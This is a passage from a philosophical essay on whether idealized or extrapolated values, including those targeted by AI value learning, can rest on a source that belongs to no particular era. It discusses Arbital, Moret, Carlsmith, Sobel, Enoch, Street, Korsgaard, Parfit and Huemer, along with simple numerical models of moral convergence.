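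Arbital grants that the extrapolated wishes of dead people are less likely to be alien than those of animals or beings elsewhere in the universe. It still leaves the dead out because they cannot object and the living can include them later. These reasons show only that leaving them out is safe for the builders, and don't bear on whether the dead would have corrected a mistake the living share.

Moret proposes the widest starting population in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. He would extrapolate the values of all present and future sentient beings, including animals and possible digital minds, and would count any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. He leaves out the dead because nothing a machine does can affect them. If the starting population were only human, other beings would be protected only as far as idealized humans cared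 about them, and Moret takes factory farming as a sign that they might not care enough. He compares a human-only population to one made up only of men. Idealized men might well want to treat women fairly, but nobody would accept that as a reason for leaving women out.

Arbital gives several reasons for leaving animals out of the starting population. First, extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes, such as ruling as God-Emperors over other animals that suffer. Second, if animals deserve a vote, humanity's extrapolated volition will give them one. Third, a minority who care intensely about animals could protect them, since most people would gain little from hurting them. Moret's comparison with extrapolating only men undermines the second reason.

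Moret's case is about protecting those who might suffer, which addresses Sen's exclusionary neglect. He does not offer it as a cure for dated values. Including animals would do little to correct those values, even though a squirrel in 1300 probably wanted much the same things as a squirrel today, because those wants have almost nothing to do with privacy, honour or ceremony. If the machine made a squirrel able to form a view on such questions, nearly all of that view would come from the procedure.

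A critic in Arbital's comments doubts that any of these boundaries is a natural place to stop, and asks what someone who suddenly became dictator of the world should do to be fair. People could justifiably object to sharing all resources equally among the living, and also to leaving everything as it was, and the critic sees no simple way to tell which is right. Including absolutely everyone seems to avoid this problem because nobody is left out to complain, but who "everyone" includes depends on what people decide to do now.

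### Policies that create their own supporters

Suppose ten people lived in the past and ten are alive now. After idealization, all twenty are undecided between two policies. Policy X would lead to 100 future people who, on reflection, favour X. Policy Y would lead to 100 different people who, on reflection, favour Y. Whichever policy the living choose, 120 people will exist in the whole of history, of whom 100 favour that policy and none favours the other. A starting population that includes the actual future will therefore approve of either policy once the living have chosen it, so it can't help them choose.

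Even if all twenty existing people preferred Y on reflection, X would still win by 100 votes to 20 if the living adopted it anyway. A generation could vindicate almost any decision by having enough descendants who were glad of it. Even Carlsmith's beings devoted to maximizing suffering could vindicate their own creation this way.

Future people might also regret the policy that led to their existence. If policy X led to 100 people who favoured policy Y, and policy Y led to 100 people who favoured policy X, the vote would go against whichever policy the living chose.

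Moret noticed a version of this problem in his own proposal. A machine that had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create vast numbers of digital minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy, and then satisfy those. He therefore proposes that the machine act, at each moment, only on the extrapolated volitions of beings who exist at that moment. New beings are included once they exist. Those already included decide which new minds to create, and Moret expects them to foresee the danger of being outnumbered.

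This stops the machine from manufacturing approval by itself, but a majority could still do so deliberately. Suppose six of the ten living people favour X, four favour Y, and the majority decides. The six adopt X, and 100 supporters of X join the population. The share of votes for Y falls from 40 per cent to less than 4 per cent. The people alive when the machine starts have far more influence than anyone who comes later, so the starting date matters again.

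Another repair is to count only the people who will exist whatever the living choose. In the original example that leaves the twenty, who are undecided, and this seems the honest answer. But large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, a point Sen takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. After a few generations, the populations that result from two such policies may have no people in common. For a choice about the distant future, the repair therefore counts only past and present people. Riley makes a narrower claim when he defends Rawls against the charge of incoherence. He says it makes sense to ask how a presently living generation would reason in the original position, and that nobody has to give a voice to every possible future person. That answers the charge, but it requires choosing one generation.

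The same repair makes the result depend on which policies are available. If ten of the twenty now favour X, ten favour Y, and five future people who will exist under either policy favour X, then X wins by 15 votes to 10. Suppose somebody then proposes a third policy, Z, which nobody wants and under which the five would never exist. The five lose their votes because they no longer exist under every available policy, and X and Y are tied at 10 votes each.

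Suppose instead that everyone who would exist on at least one option has a vote. The 100 supporters of X and the 100 supporters of Y then cancel out. But if Y would create 300 supporters rather than 100, it wins for that reason alone. Sen asks how people who never exist could take part in a decision. This question is harder for a contract theory than for an idealization, which already uses imagined versions of people and could include these too. Counting every possible person, whether or not any available policy would create them, would remove the advantage of large populations, but it would also leave no definite result. For each possible person who favours X there is another who favours Y, so the outcome would depend on how somebody chose to weight them. Firth's theory had a similar problem when every possible mind could be an ideal observer.

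Giving each era one vote limits the swamping. If the past and the present both favour Y but the living adopt X, the future's 100 supporters of X lose by two votes to one. But in the original example the past and the present abstain, so the future casts the only vote and still approves of whichever policy the living adopt. The result also depends on how one divides up time. If each century had a vote, the next five thousand years would have fifty, and the centuries after a lasting change in values could again outvote all those before it.

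This rule also gives people unequal weight. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 5 million people were alive in 8000 BC. If that generation and the present one had one vote each, a person then would have about 1,600 times the weight of a person now. Some federations accept a milder inequality by giving small states as many upper-house seats as large ones, but those states could have refused to join.

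Earlier policies, customs and differences in family size produced many of the preferences of living people, just as X and Y would each produce 100 supporters. A rule that disregards any preference for a policy that the policy itself produced would exclude both groups of supporters. But extending the rule to all preferences formed in this way would leave very little to idealize, and applying it only to future people would exempt the present generation without justification.

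## Whether an idealization can be specified without anyone's values

Widening the starting population changes who supplies the values, but somebody still has to choose the suppliers. A more radical course would be to take values from nobody at all. A short argument shows what that would require:

1. An idealization needs a procedure and something for the procedure to work on.
2. What makes each of these the right one to use is either somebody's attitudes or something else.
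3. Attitudes belong to minds that exist at particular times.
4. So an idealization can yield a standard with an undated source only if something other than attitudes supplies both parts.

The second premise is safe, because "something else" covers every remaining possibility. Someone might challenge the third by pointing to minds that never exist, whose attitudes have no date, but something would still have to settle which of these minds count, since for almost any taste there is a possible mind with the opposite taste. A procedure that ignored its input, like the fixed list of virtues mentioned earlier, would still need something to make it the right one.

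The argument concerns what makes a procedure right, not who first described it. Euclid wrote his geometry in about 300 BC, but his theorems about triangles do not depend on what people valued then. Somebody in 1952 could likewise have discovered a procedure that is right for every century. The date would matter only if the procedure owed its authority to the people of 1952, as Firth's would if "normal" meant normal in 1952.

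### Telling reflection from brainwashing

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a part of its memory reserved for goals. Engineers could make the robot smarter and better informed without changing that line, and be sure they had preserved its values. They would not need to idealize the robot to learn its values, though, because they could read the line. Humans have no such line. Their beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together, and an idealizing subjectivist defines a person's values as whatever the right idealization procedure produces from them. The subjectivist therefore cannot identify the right procedure by checking that it preserves the person's values.

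Some test is needed to decide which changes count as idealization, because drugs and blows to the head also change people's attitudes. Carlsmith's harder cases involve no injury. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether her idealized self would have read it. If she read it, she would say yes, because she would think it had improved her understanding. One possible test rules out persuasion that would have worked whatever its content, such as that of an orator who could talk people into anything. But a strict version would discard much of what people care about, since a child becomes attached to whatever home town she grows up in and to the customs of whatever century she is born into. The test would also allow the novel, which works because of what it contains.

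Carlsmith's central case is a version of himself who knows everything. No human head could hold that much, so he imagines a being with a brain the size of a galaxy, called "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe shows him its ideal world, where patterns of light ricochet among tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something that humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe compares it to happiness, mentions abstract jazz, and thinks the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Carlsmith can create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him gravely that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he were idealized in the same way. He still has to decide whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien with no claim on him.

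He considers three things that could determine which procedures deserve trust: something other than the person's attitudes, the person's current attitudes, and the attitudes the person would have after idealization.

### Full information as a neutral procedure

The facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, so the simplest neutral procedure would be to give a person all the facts. Knowledge corrects simple mistakes about means, such as mistaking petrol for gin in Williams's example. Carlsmith also sees a deeper reason for wanting complete knowledge. If there are no moral facts, a person who knows everything has all the input the world can provide, and so has no reason to delay a decision in case something new turns up.

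Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives a reason closer to the nature of desire, which is that information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible, so in a sense she wants only the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. Sobel compares giving her information with a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The tester has the taster cleanse her palate and varies the order of the flavours, so that she reacts to the ice cream and not to the taste of her toothpaste. The tester needs no opinion about which flavour should win. Giving people an accurate forecast of what each option would be like, including how it would feel, is the same kind of procedure.

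Giving a person a perfect forecast seems the best case for a procedure that belongs to no era, since it does not depend on any society's preference for calm, honour or piety. But her starting values still determine how she reacts to what she foresees, just as a taster's palate determines which flavour she prefers.

It is also doubtful that anyone could have a perfect forecast. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argued that judging lives by fully informed preferences is unworkable, because some experiences exclude others. Someone who has kissed many people can no longer learn what a first kiss is like for a person who has never kissed anybody. The judge could perhaps live one life, forget it, live the next, and get all the memories back at the end. A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, sets out Sobel's objections to this amnesia model. Suddenly remembering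 a life may be nothing like living it, and a judge with thousands of lives in memory might go mad. Having known perfection, the judge might also conclude that the limited person it is supposed to advise would be better off dead, much as people might despair of their own lives after a severe brain injury.

The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. Someone choosing between a life of attending closely to other people's feelings and a life of stubbornly ignoring them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas eating liquorice ice cream does not change a person's tastes. To appreciate either life fully, she would already have to be the right sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own with which to prefer one. Rosati also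 doubted that people must care what such an adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself would want her to.

crazy88 and the post's co-author reply with a parliament. Many versions of the person each live a different life, and some of them then vote and trade on what to do. No single mind has to hold all the experiences. But someone must decide which versions get seats, and if most possible lives would drive a person mad, choosing at random could produce a parliament of the mad. *Against utilitarianism*, another LessWrong post, replies that Sobel demands a judge who never errs, a test that no moral system could pass.

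Both replies work well for someone who wants advice, because an imperfect adviser can still know more than the person asking. They help less if the judge's verdict is what makes a life good, because then there is no independent fact for the verdict to approximate, and a disagreement between two equally qualified parliaments would leave the matter undecided. One commenter on *Against utilitarianism* accepts this and proposes that lives the informed selves rank differently are incomparable. That is reasonable if there are few such cases, but it leaves gaps in the ranking where people's sensibilities differ most, and sensibilities differ a good deal between distant centuries.

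Norlin suggests requiring only that the judge know everything the person is capable of knowing. This avoids the chameleon, but what people can know varies with their circumstances. Don Loeb, a philosopher whose 1995 article largely agrees with Sobel's, warned that limiting the information to "the science of the subject's day" would make a person's good implausibly relative. A limit set by the capacities of the human brain would be less parochial, since it would depend on the species rather than the century.

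The order in which a person learns things also makes the idealization depend on the date. If ten experiences each change how the later ones strike her, she can have them in 3,628,800 different orders, and some of these may leave her with different values. The facts give no reason to choose one order over another. The procedure cannot start from no experience either, because anyone old enough to idealize has already had years of it, in an order that depended on when she was born.

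Suppose all these problems could be overcome. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Giovanni, thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He thinks it permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two. He must give up at least one of these three views, but learning more facts about the cases may not tell him which. He could borrow a rule from science and prefer the simplest theory that fits most of his intuitions. If simplicity helps scientists, it does so because the truth about nature is often simple. If there is no independent truth about value, Giovanni needs another reason to prefer simple principles, and the obvious one is that he likes them.

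Full information may also be less neutral than it looks, since it seems able to reveal the values of only some creatures. Someone deciding whether to put down an old dog would not think to consult a galaxy-sized mind that had once been the dog. Carlsmith admits that this objection is imprecise, but he asks what makes humans different, given that galaxy Joe is so far from any of them.

### Letting people choose their own procedure

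If the facts do not determine a procedure, a person's own attitudes might. Yudkowsky's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" partly works in this way. In the notation used earlier, the starting values now select the procedure as well as supplying its input:

V = I_S(S)

If a method of idealization is right because people trust it, their era affects the result twice, through the values they start with and through the method they use to idealize them. A monk in 1300 might trust the judgments he forms after fasting and prayer, while a modern reader might trust those she forms after a night's sleep and an open debate. Each would think the other's method distorts judgment, and by that standard neither would be mistaken.

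Carlsmith also objects to this approach because people are often as torn about how to reflect as about what they want. Telling them to use the best method is like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to settle the matter by voting under the best one. He adds that the approach lets wishes about desires overrule the desires themselves without explaining why they should, and that it makes people infallible about which procedure to use. Someone who wanted to fix a few beliefs early and never learn anything more would be idealizing himself correctly by doing so.

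Horne (2022) accepts in *Too many cooks* that the actual person has to choose between idealizations. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness and good relationships and very strongly wants to protect the environment. One way of idealizing Greenie produces a conservationist, and another produces an eco-terrorist who enjoys the work and finds it meaningful. The two ideal selves would horrify each other, and there is no further standpoint from which to compare them. Horne concludes that the actual Greenie is free to decide which one has authority. This keeps the standard connected to the person it is for. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle describes the intuition behind desire-based theories as the idea that the ends used to evaluate a life must not be "completely alien to the agent's own ends and goals". But that connection also ties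 the standard to a particular time, because Greenie chooses with concerns that hardly anyone had in 1300.

To allow for mistakes about procedures, a theorist could instead define the right procedure as the one people would choose after idealization. Carlsmith objects that this defines idealization in terms of itself. The definition still requires that the values a procedure produces endorse that procedure, but Carlsmith argues that this condition is too easy to meet. Suppose the candidates are prayer, debate and a machine that produces bliss. After years of prayer, a person thinks prayer reveals what matters. The debater thinks the same of debate, and the person in the machine is sure that nobody outside it understands how good life can be. All three procedures pass. Brainwashing a person into wanting only paperclips would also pass if it made that person regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

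A commenter on *On the limits of idealized values* proposes taking small steps, with the people at each stage approving the next. Someone might first remove an urgent threat, such as a destructive conflict, and leave the later steps to people who can think in safety. This is sensible and rules out sudden brainwashing. But somebody who has not yet improved must approve the first step, and that person lives at a particular time. The commenter agrees that even the simple steps involve value judgments.

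There is also no obvious place to stop checking. Carlsmith imagines defining the good as what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another level of checking. He concludes that at some point a person has to stop trying to match an external standard and choose. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend may reject that self, even if every procedure leads to it. Idealized selves then become advisers whom people may heed or ignore. But a person makes this kind of choice at a particular time, with the concerns they have then, so it cannot give a standard a source that belongs to no time.

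### Moral facts and the broken watch

Moral facts might supply an undated source if attitudes cannot. On a realist view, lending at interest in 1270 was either wrong or permissible regardless of what anyone thought at the time, and an ideal observer is a very good way to detect which. Realism meets the requirement in the fourth step of the argument. It also changes the purpose of idealization, as David Enoch pointed out in his 2005 article "Why Idealize?".

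Enoch compares idealizing a judge to maintaining a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time does not depend on the watch and a neglected watch may fail to show it. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, a flat battery could not make the reading wrong. In a passage that *Against utilitarianism* quotes, "that this is the reading would make it right". People who idealize a judge treat the judge like an ordinary watch, but many of them also hold that the judge's reaction creates the value. Enoch thinks this second claim removes the natural reason for improving the judge. His challenge applies to Firth as well as Lewis, since Kawall's *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) places ideal observer theories among those that characterize morality by somebody's responses.

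An obvious reason to idealize is that it lets people be wrong. Naive relativism, on which an act is wrong for you if you disapprove of it, makes everyone infallible. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) rejects it because it would make moral progress impossible. Enoch grants that idealized theories give more plausible verdicts than theories built on actual desires. But he objects that a theorist who idealizes only to get those verdicts is adjusting the theory to fit answers that came from somewhere else. He makes an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, as Lewis and several others did.

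Sobel thinks the accurate forecast meets the challenge. There are independent facts for the judge to get right, but they are facts about what the options would be like, not about value. Enoch published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. I think Sobel is right that a subjectivist can have a reason to idealize, because a subjectivist can recognize that wanting something under a false description is a defect. But his answer doesn't help someone looking for a source of values that belongs to no generation, because it justifies informing the taster while leaving her palate unchanged.

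For the realist, then, the moral facts supply a standard that belongs to no generation, and idealizing observers only makes them more reliable at detecting those facts. Even this reliability is hard to establish, because we can check one person's moral judgments only against other people's. A realist who thinks calm judges are more accurate than angry ones probably thinks so because calm judges more often reach conclusions she already accepts.

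Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, argued in 2006 that evolution has strongly influenced what people value, and that a realist has to explain how this influence relates to the moral facts. Nearly everyone thinks they have special obligations to their own children, for instance, and ancestors who felt that way left more descendants. If the influence has no relation to the moral facts, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have pushed people towards the truth. If the realist instead holds that ancestors survived because they could detect moral facts, this competes with a simpler scientific explanation, which needs only the practical effects of caring for children. Value A in the earlier example likewise spread by selection whether it was admirable or dreadful.

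If natural selection distorted people's values, reflection would not obviously correct them, because people test some of their values against others that selection also influenced. Comparing eras would not reveal the error either, because a bias older than civilization would be common to all of them.

Enoch replies for the realist by starting from the premise that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured attitudes that promote survival, so it would have pushed people roughly towards the truth about value even if nobody detected that truth. Street's supporters think this begs the question, because Enoch assumes one value judgment to defend the rest. But any defence of a basic human faculty may have to make a similar assumption, as when people use their eyes to check their eyesight. The more serious limitation is that the reply supports judgments closely connected with survival,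 and does little to settle whether a safe and peaceful civilization should value privacy. Street's argument, for its part, does not rule out moral facts. It threatens people's claim to know them, and she takes that as a reason to think that value depends on attitudes.

An undated source also requires a strong form of realism, for a reason Dasgupta gives. Something is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. A community that sorts gemstones by this concept can make only true statements and still seem to be using the wrong concept. But its members might have their own counterpart of "right", which Dasgupta spells "gright", and it might be gright to use "grue". Each way of thinking then passes its own test. Pointing to some property of our concepts does not show that ours are better, because theirs will have a corresponding property. Any explanation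 of why ours are better has to end at something that matters in itself, which Dasgupta calls primitive normativity.

The same tie can arise between eras. Suppose a realist identifies "right" with whatever keeps a society stable and its members healthy. The facts about stability are the same for every observer, but people in the year 7000 might use a similar word for whatever keeps the ceremony going, and those facts are equally firm. Unless something independent of both peoples favours one word as a guide to action, choosing between them is like choosing between football's old and new offside rules. Dasgupta does not believe in any such primitive normativity and concludes that nothing is objective in the full sense. A realist can instead treat the argument as a description of what she has to defend.

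### What every agent must accept

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, looked for a source in the nature of agency. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need reasons, and they get these from some description under which they value themselves, such as parent, citizen or friend. A person can give up any of these identities, as when a soldier stops thinking of himself as a soldier, but anyone who acts for reasons still needs some such identity, and that need comes from being a reflective creature. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, meaning this capacity to act for reasons. She also argues that reasons are public in roughly the way word meanings are, so consistency requires valuing humanity in others.

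If this succeeds, every agent in every century already has what it needs to condemn slavery. Dasgupta classes such a view as subjective because it makes moral judgments true in virtue of what it is to be an agent, though they would bind every agent. Even so, the standard would not depend on the minds of any particular generation, since it would depend only on what all agents must share.

Enoch's best-known objection, from 2006, introduces the "shmagent", a creature very like an agent but without the aims that are supposed to define agency. If a shmagent is told that it is not really acting, it can answer that it is content to "shmact" and ask why it should care about being an agent. Similarly, someone might learn that trying to checkmate is part of playing chess and still need a reason to play. Korsgaard's defenders reply that nobody can ask the question without being an agent, because asking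 for reasons is something agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to care about playing it well. This is the same problem as with "right" and "gright", but about agency instead of a concept.

Still, being inescapable may be enough to make a standard belong to no generation, because a requirement that binds every possible agent could not have come from one population. The greater difficulty is how little such requirements contain. Street accepts that valuing has a structure. Someone who really takes herself to have a reason to reach the summit, and knows that she must climb to get there, has to see some reason to climb. But Street holds that reason alone yields no particular values, so what people have reason to do depends on the values they start with. She defends this with examples of "ideally coherent eccentrics". One is a Caligula who wants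 above all to torture people, has no conflicting desires and makes no mistakes of fact or logic. Horne's eco-terrorist is a milder case. According to Street, nothing in the bare idea of valuing implies that such a person is making an error.

To convict Caligula, Korsgaard's argument has to move from the value of his own humanity to the value of everyone's, and this is its least secure step. He can agree that his capacity for choice matters to him and deny that this gives him any reason to care about a prisoner's. Many philosophers have doubted that the publicity of reasons closes this gap, since Caligula can understand the prisoner's reasons without sharing them. If Street is right, agency supplies a part of the procedure that belongs to no period, such as consistency and taking the means to one's ends, but the procedure still needs starting values, which people of some period have to supply.

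### The badness of pain

Nobody needs to learn from their society that pain is bad. An infant abandoned in ancient Athens minded the cold without having any opinions about it, and an infant in the year 7000 would presumably mind it just as much. In *Hedonic Value*, Rachels (1998) argued that pleasures and "unpleasures" matter morally regardless of whose they are. On this view, a person has as much basic reason to promote a stranger's pleasure as her own, and the pleasure that a possible person would feel is a reason to create that person. If an experience has this value because of how it feels, the value does not depend on what any population approves of.

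However, the feeling by itself may not be what is bad. Some people with certain brain injuries report that they feel pain but don't mind it. If their pain is not bad for them, then ordinary pain seems to be bad because the sufferer dislikes it, and dislike is an attitude. Street argues similarly against realists that evolution made creatures dislike the sensations that accompany injury, and that a sensation nobody disliked would not obviously be bad. Sobel holds that nobody has offered a plausible alternative to letting people's desires settle such matters of taste.

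This objection is weaker than it first appears, because the dislike is the sufferer's own and occurs at the same time as the pain. A standard that counted every such dislike equally would not be using one generation's tastes to judge another's suffering. But a theorist has to justify counting this attitude while disregarding others, such as the disgust that people in one century may feel at how people in another live. A theorist who does so without relying on a moral fact is again relying on somebody's attitudes.

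A realist about pain can answer that we experience its badness directly, so evolution's explanation of why injury hurts does not cast doubt on whether hurting is bad. I find this the most persuasive case for a moral fact that anyone could know in any era, but it is most persuasive about a person's own pain. A selfish man can know how bad his toothache is and still deny that a stranger's toothache gives him any reason to act, and his own pain does not prove him wrong. To reach Rachels's conclusion, he needs a principle of impartiality, such as Sidgwick's claim that one person's good matters no more than another's.

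Felt quality may not even settle how to compare experiences. Rachels also argued that "hedonically better than" is not transitive, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Suppose that a year of ecstasy is worse than a century of very slightly less intense pleasure, and that each further trade of a little intensity for much more time is also an improvement. The series ends with an immensely long period of very faint pleasure, but many people think the year of ecstasy is better than that. If Rachels is right, the feelings do not yield a single ranking of histories. If every comparison must fit a ranking, someone has to give up one of these judgments and faces Giovanni's problem of deciding which.

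Even a complete account of pleasure and pain would leave out much of what people dispute about the distant future. If the members of a healthy civilization suffered very little but rejected privacy, their rejection of it would count neither for nor against them on this account. The view that it really is neutral, because only pleasure and pain matter, is another moral claim, and it is far less evident than the badness of agony.

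### Which views permit an undated standard

If some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, and their importance doesn't depend on any population's usage or preferences, then a standard of value can have a source that belongs to no generation. Street's argument then bears on how often people could know what that standard requires. A realist who accepts only that pain is bad can have such a standard for suffering, but not yet for privacy or ceremony. If Korsgaard is right that agency commits everyone to valuing humanity, the standard doesn't require independent moral facts. If agency requires only that people be consistent and choose effective means to their ends, it supplies part of an idealization procedure but no values.

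If value depends on people's contingent attitudes, it cannot have a source that belongs to no generation. Views of this kind include the subjectivism that Carlsmith examines and the theories of Lewis, Sobel and Street. Williams's account of reasons has the same consequence for what people have reason to do. Making the judge better informed, more imaginative or more patient does not remove the dependence, because each improvement either leaves the starting values in place or needs someone's preference to justify it. People from every era might still end up with the same values, but their agreement would depend on what they were like.

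In a reply to a comment on *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith doubts that someone who doesn't know which of these views is true can idealize anyway and leave the theory for later. The plan once attracted him because idealizing finds the moral facts if idealized attitudes always converge on them, and is still the best attempt available if they sometimes miss. If there are no such facts, idealized attitudes are what make things valuable. He became more sceptical because the plan assumes that there is one well-defined procedure. Choosing a procedure depends partly on the theory the plan was meant to postpone. A realist should prefer whichever procedure is most likely to detect the moral facts, even if everyone now alive would find the result alien, while a subjectivist has reason to reject a procedure that takes people too far from anything they care about.

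## Whether different starting eras would reach the same values

Starting a standard from one era's attitudes does no harm if every other era's attitudes would have led to the same result. That depends on whether reflection shrinks or enlarges the differences between eras.

### Reflection in one number

Let v be the weight that an era gives to compassion over honour, from 0 (only honour counts) to 1 (only compassion counts). Suppose that each round of reflection changes the weight by an averaging rule:

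v → 0.5v + 0.25

Each round moves an era's weight halfway towards 0.5. An era of duellists that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.3, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.475. A gentler era that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.525. The gap between them starts at 0.8 and halves every round, so after ten rounds it is less than 0.001, and nobody could tell from the result alone which era it came from.

Now suppose that people reflect by following precedent:

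v → 3v² − 2v³

Here v is the share of past cases in which compassion won. To settle a new case, a judge recalls three past cases at random and follows the majority. The chance that compassion won in at least two of the three is 3v² − 2v³, which becomes v for the next round. An era that starts at 0.45 goes to 0.43, 0.39, 0.34 and 0.26, and after eight rounds it is below 0.001. An era that starts at 0.55 is above 0.999 after eight rounds. The two eras end at opposite extremes even though they nearly agreed at the start and applied the same method without error.

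A general condition guarantees agreement. Write f for one round of reflection, and suppose that for some fixed number k smaller than 1, and for all starting points x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k|x − y|

Two eras that begin a distance d apart are then at most kⁿd apart after n rounds, and this shrinks towards zero. There cannot be two endpoints, because reflection leaves each endpoint where it is, so the distance between them would not shrink as the condition requires. Stefan Banach proved the general theorem in 1922, and it also covers values with many dimensions, given a suitable measure of distance. The averaging rule meets the condition with k = 0.5. The precedent rule breaks it around the middle, where a small gap grows by up to half in one round. Some rules that break the condition still bring every era to one endpoint, but that convergence needs a different explanation.

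The constant 0.25 needs scrutiny because it determines the value on which all eras converge. Under v → 0.5v + c, every era approaches 2c, which is 0.8 if c = 0.4 and 0.1 if c = 0.05. An abbot in 1300 might choose 0.05 and a philosopher today 0.4, and each could truthfully report that people of every century agree once they reflect properly. So even when all eras converge, the result can still depend on the era in which the procedure was chosen, as it did with the fixed list of virtues.

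### Why Michael Smith and Parfit expected agreement

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that what people have reason to do is what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational agent has all relevant true beliefs, has no false ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes looking for general desires that would unify and justify the agent's particular ones. Smith also held that the idea of a reason presupposes that all fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances. If they would not, there are no reasons of the kind people think they are arguing about.

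Smith was optimistic partly because moral argument has often won people over. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, quotes Smith's view that there has been considerable moral progress and that we should be quite optimistic about reaching agreement under more idealized conditions.

Derek Parfit likewise claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. Parfit was a realist, so for him agreement would be evidence that people can recognize moral truths, whereas for Smith there are no reasons at all without it. Parfit accepted that deep disagreement under these conditions would seriously threaten his view. He spent much of the book arguing that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists,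 who seem to disagree deeply, are climbing the same mountain on different sides.

Both philosophers are surely right that reflection would remove some differences. If an era admires duels partly because it believes that God gives victory to the honest man, the facts will weaken that admiration. It is harder to say whether eras would still disagree once their false beliefs were corrected. Agreement could then depend mostly on Parfit's condition about distorting influences, which needs a test for distortion that doesn't presuppose which values people should reach. Self-interest could plausibly count as a distortion. But a theorist who counted any lingering attachment to honour as one would be deciding in advance which values the eras would share.

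### Coherent strangers and the order of arguments

Street's coherent Caligula is an obvious problem for Michael Smith's claim. Parfit described a stranger case, a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a coming Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, and Michael Smith could answer that seeking unified desires would remove this exception. That answer does not apply to the suffering-maximizers and brick-eaters in *On the limits of idealized values* if their desires are already as unified as they can be.

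If reflection removes only errors and inconsistencies, it leaves the values of a coherent agent of this sort unchanged, so agents who start with different values end with different values. This is a strong objection to Smith, whose claim covers all fully rational agents. It is weaker against the more modest hope that human eras would agree, because the people of 1300 and the people of today share hunger, grief and attachment to their children, and this hope doesn't require the brick-eaters to agree. But it relies on human nature, rather than reason, to produce agreement, so it loses its support if later people alter their own natures.

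The order in which people learn things can also separate them, as with the ten experiences described earlier. This path dependence can remain even when reflection shrinks every gap. Suppose one argument, about what victims go through, moves anyone halfway to 1 (v → 0.5v + 0.5). Another, about what becomes of people who never stand their ground, moves anyone halfway to 0 (v → 0.5v). Two people start at 0.5. One hears the argument about victims first and goes to 0.75, then to 0.375. The other hears it second and goes to 0.25, then to 0.625. Both have heard the same two arguments, but they now disagree about whether compassion or honour matters more.

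Repeating the arguments does not solve this problem. Anyone who keeps alternating between them settles near 1/3 after each reminder about standing one's ground and near 2/3 after each reminder about the victims. The result then depends on when they stop, not on the era in which they started. Banach's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes the same rule in every round. Real arguments don't have the same force each time someone hears them, so the effect may be smaller in practice than in the model. A theorist could average over all the orders, but that is another choice about the procedure, and someone else might prefer to trust only the conclusions that every order supports.

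### The long liberal trend

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that history already shows values converging, and that moral truth is the reason. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), "liberalism" means a broad outlook that recognizes people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Following the reconstruction by Cofnas, the argument runs roughly as follows:

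1. Societies have converged on liberal practices and values over a wide range of issues.
2. Moral realism predicts convergence.
3. The denial of moral realism predicts divergence.
4. So the truth of liberalism explains the convergence better than culture or evolution does.

Several historical changes support the first premise. Europe had about 35 murders a year for every 100,000 people in 1300 and has about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half were when Huemer wrote. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, and slavery is now illegal everywhere. Huemer thinks this cannot be a random walk, because the changes fit a single outlook, have kept the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. Genetic evolution is far too slow to explain changes like the decline of racism in the United States in the 1960s.

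His own explanation starts with people who are a little less biased than their neighbours. They see slightly past the errors of their time and win others over, partly because such people tend to be articulate and influential. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but refused to tolerate atheists, because doing so was too far from the norms he grew up with. Later reformers, who grew up with Locke's kind of tolerance, could extend it further.

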